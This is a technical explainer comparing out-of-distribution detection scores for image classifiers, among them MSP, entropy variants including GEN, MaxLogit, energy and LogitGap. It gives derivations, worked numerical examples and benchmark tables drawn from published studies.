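MSP's main limitation is that it also gives low scores to familiar images that the classifier mislabels, and no choice of temperature removes this problem. MSP was originally meant to detect such mistakes, and Hendrycks and Gimpel showed that it separated correctly classified test images from misclassified ones with an AUROC of 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100. A score that is good at finding mistakes among ID images will tend to mix those mistakes with the OOD images.

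Krumpl and colleagues measured this by splitting the ID images into correctly and wrongly classified groups and comparing each group with OOD images. They also measured how well each score separates the two ID groups. The table gives their AUROC, in percent, for three scores across 56 ResNet-50 classifiers. The KNN score uses distances between features, and the GRAM score uses correlations between them.

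| | MSP | KNN | GRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified ID vs OOD | 90.72 | 89.13 | 89.67 |
| Wrongly classified ID vs OOD | 67.70 | 83.96 | 89.66 |
| Correctly vs wrongly classified ID | 84.75 | 63.15 | 50.03 |

Of the three methods, MSP is the best at separating OOD images from correctly classified images and by far the worst at separating them from misclassified ones. GRAM separates OOD images from both groups equally well, and its score is almost unrelated to whether the label is right (50% is chance).

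The overall AUROC is the average of the first two rows, weighted by the share of ID images in each group. For the study's standard ResNet-50, which has an accuracy of 76.19%, the weighted averages are about 85.2% for MSP, 87.9% for KNN and 89.7% for GRAM. MSP's overall deficit therefore comes entirely from the ID images that the classifier misclassifies. But KNN and GRAM both require training data, so someone with only the classifier can't switch to them.

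MSP does more than detect errors. Its 67.70% is well above chance, and Krumpl and colleagues report that on the standard ResNet-50, all 21 of their detectors scored misclassified ID images above OOD images more often than chance. The difference between the two ID groups also depends on the classifier. It almost disappeared for networks trained on blended images (MixUp and CutMix), although these networks were worse at detecting OOD images overall.

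FPR95 makes the problem more visible than AUROC does. At 76.19% accuracy, a detector that accepts 95% of ID images has to accept at least 79% of the misclassified ones (18.81 out of every 23.81). The general formula, for an accuracy a below 95%, is

(0.95 − a) / (1 − a)

For the Swin transformer that Liu and colleagues used, with an accuracy of 85.27%, the minimum is 66%.

The threshold therefore has to be low enough to accept most of the images the classifier misclassifies. Many OOD images also have an MSP above that threshold. A poor FPR95 for MSP on ImageNet results largely from trying to accept these misclassified images.

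### When rejecting likely errors is useful

Many operators wouldn't want to keep those images. Hendrycks and Gimpel give the example of a medical diagnosis model that should flag difficult cases for a person to look at. A wrong diagnosis does harm whether the patient's disease is missing from the model's list or is on the list but wasn't recognised. In such a system, the detector should accept correctly classified images and reject everything else.

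MSP does well by that standard. If OOD images and misclassified ID images are equally common, the AUROC for separating correctly classified images from the other two groups is the average of the first and third rows of the table. That average is about 87.7% for MSP, 76.1% for KNN and 69.9% for GRAM, the reverse of their order on OOD detection alone. GRAM would accept most of the misclassified images because they are in-distribution and it gives them scores to match.

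Whether to use the maximum softmax probability (MSP) depends on what happens after an image is rejected. If a person reviews every rejected image and corrects its label, they may not need to know why the detector rejected it. A biologist searching a photo collection for species missing from the label set does need to know, because MSP would also return blurred or ambiguous pictures of species the classifier already covers. Lowering the threshold would remove some of these pictures, but the detector would also treat more of the new species as known.

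## What does entropy add to the largest probability?

MSP uses only the largest of the 1,000 probabilities, whereas an entropy uses all of them to measure how widely the classifier spreads its probability over the classes. Entropy is lowest when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has an equal share. The detection score is the negated entropy. Values below without a minus sign are entropies, and a lower entropy means an image is more likely ID.

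### Shannon, Rényi, collision and generalized entropies

The Shannon entropy is

H(p) = −Σ_j p_j log p_j

with the natural logarithm. The Rényi entropy has a setting α, called the order, which can be any positive number except 1:

H_α(p) = log(Σ_j p_j^α) / (1 − α)

As α approaches 1, the Rényi entropy becomes the Shannon entropy. At α = 2 it is the collision entropy, −log Σ_j p_j², where the sum is the probability that two labels drawn independently from p are the same. As α approaches infinity, the largest probability dominates Σ_j p_j^α and the Rényi entropy approaches −log(max_c p_c), which ranks images exactly as MSP does. Lower values of α give the small probabilities more influence.

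Liu and colleagues take the term "generalized entropy" from the statistics of scoring rules. It means any differentiable, concave function G of the probabilities, and they add the condition that swapping two classes leaves G unchanged. The Shannon entropy meets these conditions. GEN uses the family

G_γ(p) = Σ_j p_j^γ (1 − p_j)^γ

with γ between 0 and 1. At the upper end, γ = 1, the sum equals 1 − Σ_j p_j², so it ranks images exactly as the collision entropy does. At low γ, the factor (1 − p_j)^γ is close to 1 for every class with a small probability. G_γ is then close to Σ_j p_j^γ, the sum inside a Rényi entropy of order γ.

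### With two classes, every entropy ranks images as MSP does

If a classifier has only two classes and the larger probability, the MSP, is m, then the other is 1 − m, so every entropy depends on m alone. If an entropy strictly decreases as m rises from 1/2 to 1, its negative ranks images in the same order as MSP.

- **Shannon.** The derivative with respect to m is log((1 − m)/m), which is negative for m above 1/2.
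- **Rényi.** The derivative of m^α + (1 − m)^α is α(m^(α−1) − (1 − m)^(α−1)). For α above 1 this is positive, so the sum rises, and dividing its logarithm by the negative number 1 − α turns the rise into a fall. For α below 1 the sum falls and 1 − α is positive, so the entropy falls again.
- **Collision.** This is the Rényi case α = 2.
- **Generalized.** G_γ equals 2(m(1 − m))^γ, and m(1 − m) falls as m moves away from 1/2.

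With two classes, then, all these scores have the same AUROC and FPR95 as MSP. Any difference between an entropy and MSP with more classes must come from how the classifier spreads the remaining probability.

### How much the spread can matter

The Shannon entropy splits exactly into a part that depends on MSP and a part that depends on the spread. Let r be the probabilities of all the other classes, rescaled to sum to one. Then

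H(p) = [−m log m − (1 − m) log(1 − m)] + (1 − m) · H(r)

The part in square brackets is the entropy of a two-class classifier with the same MSP. The last term is zero if a single class holds all the remaining probability, and reaches (1 − m) · log(C − 1) if the other C − 1 classes share it equally.

| MSP | Two-class part | Most the spread can add, 10 classes | Most the spread can add, 1,000 classes |
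|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 1.099 | 3.453 |
| 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.220 | 0.691 |
| 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.022 | 0.069 |
| 0.999 | 0.0079 | 0.0022 | 0.0069 |

For an image with an MSP of 0.9, the spread over the other classes can contribute more to the entropy than the two-class part when there are 1,000 classes, but not when there are ten. With ten classes, the largest share the spread can contribute shrinks further as the MSP approaches 1.

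Shannon entropy puts the husky and the T-Rex described earlier in the right order, whereas MSP ranked them in the wrong order. The entropy is 1.28 for the husky, where three breeds hold almost all the probability, and 3.98 for the T-Rex, where almost half the probability is spread thinly over 999 classes.

### Entropy on overconfident networks

The gain on real classifiers has been much smaller than that example suggests. In *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Macêdo, Ren and colleagues (2020) trained DenseNets and ResNets on three sets of small images (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the house-number digits of SVHN). They used each network to score images with both MSP and negated Shannon entropy. On the two ten-class sets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, switching from MSP to entropy changed the AUROC by −0.2 to +0.7 percentage points, depending on the network and the OOD images. On CIFAR-100 the gain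 was 1.4 to 2.0 points.

Macêdo and colleagues concluded that entropy does not significantly beat MSP on the overconfident networks that ordinary training produces. Cross-entropy training pushes the true class's probability towards 1, which leaves little to spread among the other classes. The larger gain on CIFAR-100 fits the split above, since the spread can vary more when there are more classes.

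The gain is similar in the ImageNet results collected by Liu and colleagues. Averaged over six classifiers and four OOD sets, the Shannon entropy had an AUROC of 83.09%, 1.5 points above MSP. The gain ranged from 0.8 points on ResNet-50-D to 2.6 on the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The entropy's average FPR95 was 57.63%, 3.9 points lower than MSP's, but its FPR95 was higher than MSP's on two of the six classifiers, BiT and RepVGG. The Shannon entropy was therefore not much more useful with 1,000 classes than with 100, though the two studies also used different networks and OOD images.

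Macêdo and colleagues proposed changing the training instead. In their IsoMax loss, each logit is the negative distance between the image's features and a learned point for that class. The logits are multiplied by 10 during training but not afterwards, which makes the final probabilities far more even. With entropy as the score, a DenseNet trained this way on CIFAR-100 separated Tiny ImageNet images from CIFAR-100 ones with an AUROC of 92.8%, against 78.7% after ordinary training. Their main comparison doesn't include MSP on an IsoMax network, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from entropy.

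Someone with a trained classifier can't change the loss it was trained with, and adjusting the temperature afterwards may not make up for that. Macêdo and colleagues found that a DenseNet trained on SVHN without the multiplier, with its temperature then set to 0.1 or 10, gave worse detection than one trained with it. GEN leaves the classifier as it is and changes the entropy formula.

### Deriving GEN

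Liu and colleagues start their derivation by assuming that most classification losses are lowest, or nearly so, when the classifier gives one class all the probability. They therefore expect confident predictions on images close to the training data, and look for a measure of how far p is from complete uncertainty, which is the uniform distribution u that gives each of the C classes a probability of 1/C.

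They measure the distance with a Bregman divergence. For a concave function G, it is the gap between G and its tangent plane:

D_G(p‖q) = G(q) + (p − q)·∇G(q) − G(p)

The first two terms together give the height at p of the plane tangent to G at q. A concave function never rises above its tangent planes, so the divergence is never negative.

Now set q = u. Swapping classes leaves G unchanged, and at u all classes have the same probability, so G must have the same slope κ in every class's direction there. The middle term becomes

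(p − u)·∇G(u) = κ(Σ_j p_j − Σ_j u_j) = κ(1 − 1) = 0

which leaves

D_G(p‖u) = G(u) − G(p)

Because G(u) is the same for every image, ranking images by −G(p) is the same as ranking them by the divergence of p from the uniform distribution u. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p to u when G is the Shannon entropy, and the squared Euclidean distance between p and u when G(p) = 1 − Σ_j p_j².

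Finally, G_γ is concave because it is a sum of concave functions. Each term is p(1 − p) raised to a power γ between 0 and 1. The function p(1 − p) is concave, and raising a positive number to such a power is an increasing, concave operation, so each term is concave.

The derivation applies to every symmetric generalized entropy, so it gives no reason to prefer G_γ to the Shannon entropy. That preference is based on experiments and a second argument about sensitivity.

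### Why a small γ magnifies small departures from certainty

The next table gives three entropies for a two-class classifier that assigns probability p to its less likely class. Each value is a percentage of that entropy's maximum, which occurs at p = 0.5.

| p | Shannon | G_γ, γ = 0.5 | G_γ, γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46.9 | 60.0 | 90.3 |
| 0.01 | 8.1 | 19.9 | 72.4 |
| 0.001 | 1.1 | 6.3 | 57.6 |
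| 0.000001 | 0.002 | 0.2 | 28.9 |

At p = 0.001, where the classifier is 99.9% certain, the Shannon entropy is about 1% of its maximum, but the generalized entropy with γ = 0.1 is already above half of its maximum. This is because the generalized entropy rises more steeply near zero. For small p, p^γ(1 − p)^γ is close to p^γ, whose slope, γ/p^(1−γ), grows without limit as p approaches zero, and much faster than the slope of −p log p.

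All three columns rank two-class images identically, so magnifying small departures doesn't by itself improve a score. It matters because G_γ adds up many terms. With γ = 0.1, reducing a probability from 0.1 to 0.001 shrinks its term by only about a third, so a hundred classes with small probabilities can outweigh two or three with large ones.

### The algorithm

With the settings that Liu and colleagues chose, γ = 0.1 and M = 100, GEN works as follows:

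1. Run the image through the classifier and take its 1,000 softmax probabilities.
2. Sort the probabilities and keep the 100 largest.
3. For each one, compute p^0.1 · (1 − p)^0.1.
4. Add up the 100 results and put a minus sign in front of the total to get the score.

GEN needs no gradients, features or second pass through the network, so it probably adds little time. Macêdo and colleagues timed a similar calculation, the Shannon entropy, using a CIFAR-10 DenseNet on an ordinary processor. Each image took 18.1 milliseconds with MSP and 19.4 with entropy, while ODIN's changes to the image took 242.4 on their own.

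### A worked example

Take three images and, to begin with, a classifier with 100 classes.

- Image A has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for two classes and 10⁻⁸ for each of the other 98.
- Image B has 0.9 for one class, and the other 99 share the remaining 0.1 equally.
- Image C has 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 for three classes, such as three dog breeds, and 10⁻⁸ for each of the other 97.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
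| MSP | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Collision entropy | 0.20 | 0.21 | 1.08 |
| Shannon entropy | 0.33 | 0.78 | 1.09 |
| Generalized entropy, γ = 0.1 | 17.1 | 50.4 | 18.0 |

MSP can't separate A from B. Collision entropy barely separates them, because squaring makes B's small probabilities negligible. Shannon entropy separates them clearly, and the generalized entropy of B is almost three times that of A.

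Image C shows a larger difference between the formulas. MSP, the collision entropy and the Shannon entropy all rank it as the least familiar of the three. The generalized entropy puts it next to A, because both have a few plausible classes and almost no probability elsewhere. That ranking is better if C is a husky that the classifier can't distinguish from two similar breeds. With a low γ, splitting the probability between a few classes barely affects the score, while spreading a little of it over many classes makes the image score as much less familiar.

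Suppose the classifier had 900 more classes, each with a probability of 10⁻⁹ on image A and 10⁻¹² on image B. Together they would hold less than one millionth of the probability on either image, and the Shannon entropies would stay at 0.33 and 0.78. But each new class would add (10⁻⁹)^0.1, or about 0.126, to the generalized entropy of A, and about 0.063 to that of B.

| Generalized entropy, γ = 0.1 | A | B |
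|---|---|---|
| Original 100 classes | 17.1 | 50.4 |
| All 1,000 classes | 130.4 | 107.2 |
| 100 largest of 1,000 | 17.1 | 50.4 |

With all 1,000 classes in the sum, A has the higher entropy and the order reverses. The difference between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹² outweighs the difference between one plausible alternative and 99. Liu and colleagues regard variation among such tiny probabilities as mostly random, so they include only the M largest probabilities in the sum. In the example, this restores the original values exactly.

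### What truncation changes

Cutting the sum off also means that it is no longer largest for the uniform distribution. If all 1,000 classes have a probability of 0.001, the 100 terms add up to 50.1. If 100 classes have a probability of 0.01 each and the rest have zero, they add up to 63.0. GEN therefore scores a uniform prediction over 1,000 classes as more familiar than a uniform prediction over 100.

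It even ranks the uniform distribution slightly above image B, whose entropy is 50.4 although one class has 90% of the probability. The largest probability adds little directly, because a single term can't exceed 0.87. In image A, the 98 classes at 10⁻⁸ contribute 15.5 of the total of 17.1. The largest probability affects the total mainly by limiting how much probability is left for the other 99 classes.

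Entropies of this size are plausible in practice, though a perfectly uniform output is unlikely. Liu and colleagues plot GEN scores for the Swin transformer that run from roughly −60 to −40. With a score of −17.1, image A would have a far more certain prediction than the images in those plots.

Some training recipes, such as label smoothing, also produce outputs that look more like B than A. Label smoothing trains a classifier to be slightly less than fully certain. With 1,000 classes and the common setting of 0.1, the target is about 0.9 for the true class and 0.0001 for each of the others, and a classifier that matched it exactly would get a GEN score of −40.2. Liu and colleagues include label smoothing among the losses that fit their assumption. GEN can work on such a classifier as long as the classifier spreads even more probability over the leading classes when an image is OOD.

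### Tests of M and γ

Liu and colleagues varied M from 2 to 1,000 with γ fixed at 0.1. They found that M = 100 was sufficient on Swin and BiT and generally worked well on the other four classifiers. Using more probabilities made detection worse on three of those four, but not on ViT. So an M that suits most classifiers can discard useful information in the small probabilities of another.

Liu and colleagues found the same pattern with the energy score. They computed the log-sum-exp over only the largest logits, and including more logits generally hurt, again except on ViT. Using one logit gives MaxLogit, and using all 1,000 gives the ordinary energy score. Going from one to all lowered the average AUROC from 75.47% to 71.25% on ResNet-50-D but raised it from 94.56% to 94.89% on ViT. On most of these networks, then, the low logits also hurt a score that doesn't magnify them, so GEN's small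 exponent is not the only reason it needs truncation.

Liu and colleagues tested values of γ from 0.1 to 0.9, with M fixed at 100. Lower values gave better AUROC and FPR95 on average for Swin and BiT, and raising γ hardly improved results for the other four classifiers. They chose 0.1, the lowest value they tested, so an even smaller γ might do better.

With both settings fixed, GEN's AUROC averaged 85.74% over the six classifiers, 2.7 points above the Shannon entropy and 4.2 above MSP. However, Liu and colleagues chose those settings using results on the same OOD sets. Their formula for the Shannon entropy, like GEN's, sums only the M largest probabilities. If they ran it as written, GEN's lead over the Shannon entropy comes from the small exponent, not from truncation.

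The choices of γ and M also depend on each other. Without truncation, the smallest probabilities determine the ranking when γ is low, as in the example. GEN can also fail when the sum includes very few classes. At M = 1 the score is −(m(1 − m))^γ, which is the same for an MSP of 0.1 as for an MSP of 0.9. A label set of a different size needs a new choice of M. Liu and colleagues describe their setting as about 10% of the classes, which would give M = 1 for CIFAR-10.

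### Sensitivity to temperature

Liu and colleagues call GEN's AUROC relatively insensitive to temperature. In the temperature test described earlier, it varied by 7.2 points, compared with 10.5 for MSP and 26.4 for energy.

The exponent probably explains part of this. Apart from a factor shared by all classes, p^0.1 equals exp(z/10), the same term a softmax has at a temperature of 10. GEN's terms for the lower-ranked classes therefore behave as they would at a high temperature. If a developer sets T = 0.2, that temperature is still 2, which may be why GEN's AUROC held up much better than MSP's at that setting.

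GEN is less stable at higher temperatures, and its FPR95 more than doubled between T = 1 and T = 5. Calibrating an overconfident classifier means raising its temperature, so a calibrated model is likely to have a higher temperature than the models in the tests.

### Other entropies in recent work

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compares 22 scores. The entropies among them include GEN, Rényi entropy, collision entropy and a score labelled GE. GE is probably guessing entropy, the average number of guesses needed to find the label when guessing the most probable classes first.

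The ID datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20, and TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. The classifiers were VGG-13 convolutional networks trained from scratch and vision transformers fine-tuned from pretrained weights. For each setting, statistical tests identified the scores that could not be distinguished from the best one.

GEN and MSP were among the leaders at detecting ID images that the classifier had mislabelled, for both convolutional networks and transformers. On OOD images, other kinds of score mostly led. For the convolutional networks, energy and MaxLogit led most consistently when the OOD images resembled the ID images, and feature-based scores became stronger as the resemblance decreased. For the transformers, the leaders were mostly scores that measure the error in reconstructing an image's features from the main directions of the training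 features. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier mention only one entropy among the leaders on OOD images, GE, for transformers trained on TinyImageNet and tested on the least similar images.

Their method should, if anything, have favoured the entropies. They compared OOD images only with correctly classified ID images, which removes the errors that pull down scores such as MSP. They also tuned the temperature of every logit-based score on ID validation images. Replacing Shannon entropy with Rényi or collision entropy therefore seems unlikely to help much on label sets of this size.

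The result is weaker evidence about ImageNet because none of the four main ID sets has more than 200 classes, and GEN's truncation and small exponent address a problem that grows with the number of classes. Many of the scores that beat GEN require training features, and energy and MaxLogit require the logits.

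## What is lost when logits become probabilities?

MaxLogit (max_c z_c) and the energy score (log Σ_c exp(z_c)) both use the logits, so a customer who receives only probabilities seems unable to compute either. How much the customer loses depends on how the developer trained the classifier, and may be nothing in some cases.

### The arguments for MaxLogit and energy

Hendrycks and colleagues proposed MaxLogit because similar classes split the probability between them, as in the husky example. They add that the number of classes doesn't affect the logits, because logits don't have to sum to one.

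MaxLogit also suits multi-label classifiers, which give a separate yes-or-no probability for each class because a photograph may show both a dog and a bicycle. When Hendrycks and colleagues tested one on MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, MaxLogit had an AUROC of 90.3%. Applying a softmax to the same logits and using MSP lowered the AUROC by 19.6%, presumably in part because softmax divides probability among the objects in a photograph.

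Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, took the energy score from energy-based models, which assign low energy to familiar inputs and high energy to unfamiliar ones. The score is the negative of that energy. An earlier paper, *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019), had shown that the logits of any classifier define a probability density over images:

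p(x) = (1/Z) · Σ_c exp(z_c(x))

Z is the same for every image, so ranking images by energy score is the same as ranking them by this density.

Liu, Owens and colleagues argue that ordinary training gives familiar images a high density, which the density formula alone doesn't guarantee. For one training image, a small gradient step on the logits raises the true class's logit in proportion to 1 − p_y, where p_y is that class's probability, and lowers every other logit in proportion to its own probability. The energy score then changes in proportion to p_y − Σ_j p_j², which is positive whenever the true class is clearly the most probable. If the true class has probability 0.8 and two other classes have 0.1 each, this expression equals 0.8 − 0.66 = 0.14.

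On a network trained on CIFAR-10, replacing MSP with energy lowered the average FPR95 from 51.04% to 33.01%, while the average AUROC rose only from 90.90% to 91.88%. Liu, Owens and colleagues give the example of a CIFAR-10 image with an MSP of 1.0 and an image of a house number with an MSP of 0.99. The two images' energy scores, 11.19 and 7.11, are much easier to tell apart.

### Only one number is missing

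Adding the same constant k to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by exp(k), so the probabilities stay the same, but MaxLogit and the energy score both rise by k. For example, the logits 5, 3 and 1 give the same probabilities as 15, 13 and 11, but MaxLogit is 5 for the first set and 15 for the second.

Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

log p_c = z_c − log Σ_j exp(z_j)

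The last term is the same for every class, so log p_a − log p_b equals z_a − z_b for any two classes. Someone who has all the probabilities can therefore recover every difference between logits. The only thing missing is their common level, which the mean logit z̄ measures. Averaging the equation over the C classes and rearranging gives

energy = z̄ − (1/C) Σ_c log p_c

MaxLogit = z̄ + log p_max − (1/C) Σ_c log p_c

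Everything on the right except z̄ can be computed from the probabilities. Leaving z̄ out doesn't change the ranking if it is the same for every image, but could make detection worse or better if it varies.

In the earlier example of a triceratops and a T-Rex with the same MSP, MaxLogit can separate the two images only because their mean logits are about 5 and −5. A classifier whose mean logit is always zero would give both images a top logit of 9.99 and a logit of −0.01 for every other class, so MaxLogit couldn't separate them either.

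In the husky example, however, where MSP ranked a T-Rex as more familiar than a husky, the softmax removes no information that matters. The mean logits are only 0.03 for the husky and 0.007 for the T-Rex. The MaxLogit formula without z̄ can be computed from the probabilities alone, and it gives 9.97 for the husky and 6.99 for the T-Rex, which is the right order. MSP fails here because of how it combines the gaps between logits.

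The CIFAR-10 example may be of the same kind. If the mean logit is zero and the nine lower logits are equal, energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11 correspond to MSPs of about 0.99996 and 0.997. These probabilities differ, but both round to 1.00 at two decimals.

### Does training fix the mean logit?

For one training image, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a logit is p_c − 1 for the true class and p_c for every other class. These gradients sum to 1 − 1 = 0. Label smoothing and blended labels don't change this, because their target probabilities also sum to 1.

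The gradient for each row of the last layer's weight matrix is the gradient for that row's logit multiplied by the features h, so the row gradients also sum to zero. In *Neural Mechanics*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020) derive this from the fact that adding a constant to every logit leaves the loss unchanged. They show that the sum of the rows keeps its initial value throughout training if gradient steps are infinitely small and there is no weight decay. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) contains the same result for the mean row. *Transformative or Conservative?* (2025) proves that a softmax layer with m input features has exactly m independent quantities that stay constant in this way, one sum per feature.

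The mean logit depends only on the mean row w̄ and the mean constant b̄:

z̄ = w̄ · h + b̄

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Since the loss gradients don't move the mean row, decay is the only thing that does, and it pulls the row towards zero. Long training with plain gradient descent should therefore bring z̄ close to zero, or close to the constant b̄ if the developer exempts the constants from decay. In the first case

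energy = −(1/C) Σ_c log p_c

and someone who has only the probabilities loses nothing. This conclusion about detection is a deduction from the training dynamics. None of the three papers tests it.

The decay is strong enough in practice. A common ResNet-50 recipe for ImageNet shrinks the initial mean row by a factor of more than ten million. It runs for 90 epochs of about 5,000 steps each, with a momentum of 0.9, a weight decay of 0.0001 and a learning rate that starts at 0.1 and falls tenfold after epoch 30 and again after epoch 60. The mean row also starts out small, because each of its entries is an average of 1,000 independent random weights, which largely cancel out.

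Adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which developers often use for transformers, need not preserve the zero sum because they rescale each weight's gradient by its recent size. Suppose the gradients for three classes are −0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Adam's first step moves all three weights by the same distance, one up and two down, so their sum changes. The argument also fails for classifiers trained with a separate yes-or-no loss per class, because adding a constant to every logit changes that loss.

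Averaging the rows of W is a way to check a particular classifier without any images. If the average is not zero, subtracting it from every row leaves all the probabilities unchanged but can change the AUROC of MaxLogit and energy. Two classifiers that give identical probabilities for every image can therefore have different AUROCs with these scores.

### Evidence from trained networks

*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) lists average logits for a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10 images, the largest logit averages 9.02 and the other logits average −0.12. On out-of-distribution images of house numbers, the averages are 5.51 and 0.84. If "the other logits" means all nine, as the caption indicates, the mean logit is 0.79 on CIFAR-10 images and 1.31 on house numbers. The mean would then be neither zero nor constant,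 and leaving it out would help detection because it is higher on the out-of-distribution images.

But elsewhere in the paper the same symbol means an average over only the higher-ranked logits. If it means that here too, the mean over all ten could still be zero, so the table doesn't settle the matter.

Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025) found in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* that the best of the three simple scores depends on the network. On MobileNetV3, energy had an FPR95 of 64.33%, against 74.95% for MSP. On ResNet-50-D, MSP did better, with 77.82% against 86.06% for energy. They attribute this to the logits below the largest, which raise the energy score, lower MSP and don't affect MaxLogit.

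The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the logits' common level. To measure that, one would have to compute −(1/C) Σ_c log p_c on the same networks and compare it with energy. If the two did equally well on MobileNetV3, a customer with only the probabilities could get the full ten-point improvement over MSP.

Gursoy and Mansard subtract each class's average logit on ID images before computing the energy score, because some classes get high logits on almost every image. This removes fixed differences between classes, whereas the softmax removes the overall level of an image's logits, which can vary from image to image.

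Even where the mean logit is zero, the customer needs all 1,000 probabilities, with enough digits, to recover the logits. The average of log p_c gives every class the same weight, so a class with a probability of 10⁻⁸ counts as much as the most probable one. If the interface rounds that probability to zero, its logarithm is minus infinity, and so is the average.

### LogitGap

LogitGap, the score that Liang and colleagues propose, needs fewer probabilities. It sorts the logits from largest to smallest and subtracts the average of the next N − 1 from the largest:

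S(x) = z_(1) − (1/(N − 1)) Σ_{j=2}^{N} z_(j)

Here z_(j) is the j-th largest logit. Liang and colleagues observed that ID images tend to have a higher largest logit than OOD images and lower logits for the other classes, so both differences widen the gap for ID images. They leave out the lowest logits because these overlap heavily between ID and OOD images.

They choose N in two ways. The simple version sets it to 20% of the number of classes, or 200 for ImageNet. The adaptive version makes artificial OOD examples from 100 ID images by mixing the features of images from different classes and adding random noise. It then picks the N for which the average of logits 2 to N on the artificial examples most exceeds the average on ID images. This gave N = 88 for ImageNet. Unlike the simple version, the adaptive version needs ID images and access to the features.

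Liang and colleagues present LogitGap as a way to keep information that the softmax loses. But the score uses only differences between logits, so log-probabilities give exactly the same value:

S(x) = log p_(1) − (1/(N − 1)) Σ_{j=2}^{N} log p_(j)

Someone whose interface returns the 200 largest probabilities can compute LogitGap with N = 200.

Their own example of lost information shows the same thing. Two images with logits (0.5596, −0.9808, −0.9808) and (0.9783, −0.6311, −0.4976) both have an MSP of 0.70. MaxLogit separates them, at 0.56 and 0.98, but LogitGap barely does, at 1.540 and 1.543. The images differ mainly in the overall level of their logits, which LogitGap and MSP both ignore.

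### GEN with a very small exponent

LogitGap is also closely related to GEN, the entropy score that sums p^γ(1 − p)^γ over the M largest probabilities. When γ is small enough, p^γ is approximately 1 + γ log p, and the same holds for 1 − p. Substituting both into the formula gives

GEN ≈ −M − γ Σ_{j=1}^{M} [log p_(j) + log(1 − p_(j))]

Dropping the constant −M and dividing by γM doesn't change the ranking, and leaves

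−(1/M) Σ_{j=1}^{M} log p_(j) − (1/M) Σ_{j=1}^{M} log(1 − p_(j))

The part before the second minus sign is the average gap between the energy score and the M largest logits. LogitGap uses the largest logit instead of the energy score and leaves that logit out of the mean. When one class has almost all the probability, energy and the largest logit are nearly equal, so the two gaps are similar. When three dog breeds share the probability, energy is higher than the largest logit, and GEN's gap makes the image look somewhat more in-distribution than LogitGap's does.

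The remaining part is a confidence term that grows as the largest probability approaches one. With M = 100, this term is usually small. For example, a top probability of 0.99 adds only about 0.05, while the average gap is often several units.

LogitGap ranks the three invented images from the earlier GEN example in the same order as GEN does. With N = 100, image A (probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1) scores 18.2, image C (three similar breeds) scores 17.2, and image B (0.1 spread over 99 classes) scores 6.8.

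At the recommended γ = 0.1, however, this expansion is only a rough guide, because it requires γ log p to be close to zero and many of the probabilities are too small for that.

| p | p^0.1 | 1 + 0.1 log p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.933 | 0.931 |
| 0.1 | 0.794 | 0.770 |
| 0.01 | 0.631 | 0.539 |
| 0.0001 | 0.398 | 0.079 |
| 0.000001 | 0.251 | −0.382 |

The approximation is good for the leading classes and poor for the rest. In LogitGap, a tenfold drop in any lower-ranked probability changes the score by the same amount. In GEN with γ = 0.1, a drop from 0.1 to 0.01 changes the sum by about 0.16, while a drop from 0.00001 to 0.000001 changes it by about 0.06. GEN therefore gives less weight to the low-ranked classes even before it leaves the lowest of them out of the sum.

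### Does LogitGap's theorem apply to ordinary MSP?

Liang and colleagues support LogitGap with a theorem about its false positive rate, the share of OOD images that a detector accepts. It states that LogitGap's rate is no higher than that of MSP at temperature T if

T > 2(C − 1)

For 1,000 classes, the temperature T must exceed 1,998, whereas ordinary MSP uses T = 1. The proof assumes that all logits lie between −1 and 1, as they do in CLIP, a model that compares images with written class names. If an ordinary classifier's logits ranged from −20 to 20, the same reasoning would require a T of nearly 40,000.

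The theorem would be of little use even at such temperatures, because MSP then ranks images by the largest logit minus the mean logit, as LogitGap does with all the classes. Their false positive rates are therefore practically the same.

The proof has a gap as well. Its last step needs a stronger condition than the theorem states:

T ≥ 2(C − 1) · λ / (λ − 1/C)

where λ is the MSP threshold. At high temperatures every MSP is close to 1/C, so λ − 1/C is tiny and the right-hand side is huge. With logits between −1 and 1, no MSP can exceed 1/(1 + (C − 1)exp(−2/T)). For any threshold between 1/C and that limit, the right-hand side is larger than C · T. The condition would then require T to be more than C times itself, which is impossible.

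The experiments with CLIP suggest that LogitGap's advantage over MSP comes from leaving out the low logits, which the theorem doesn't cover. CLIP's logits span such a narrow range that a softmax at T = 1 behaves like one at a high temperature. With ImageNet as the ID set and NINCO as the OOD set, LogitGap had an FPR95 of 79.65% when it used nearly all the classes, and MSP had 79.67%. Reducing N to about 95 lowered LogitGap's FPR95 to 77.34%. On ImageNet-O, LogitGap had an FPR95 of 75.90% with nearly all the classes and 71.85% with the smaller N, and MSP had 75.85%.

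### LogitGap on an ImageNet classifier

Liang and colleagues also tested LogitGap on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The table gives AUROC before the slash and FPR95 after it, in percent.

| OOD images | MSP | MaxLogit | Energy | LogitGap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 73.20 / 73.60 | 72.51 / 76.19 | 72.08 / 76.53 | 72.51 / 75.48 |
| NINCO | 82.05 / 54.13 | 80.41 / 59.49 | 79.70 / 60.61 | 82.25 / 53.64 |
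| iNaturalist | 91.70 / 29.55 | 91.16 / 30.59 | 90.63 / 31.33 | 92.24 / 26.68 |
| Textures | 87.21 / 50.59 | 88.39 / 46.12 | 88.70 / 45.77 | 87.15 / 47.11 |
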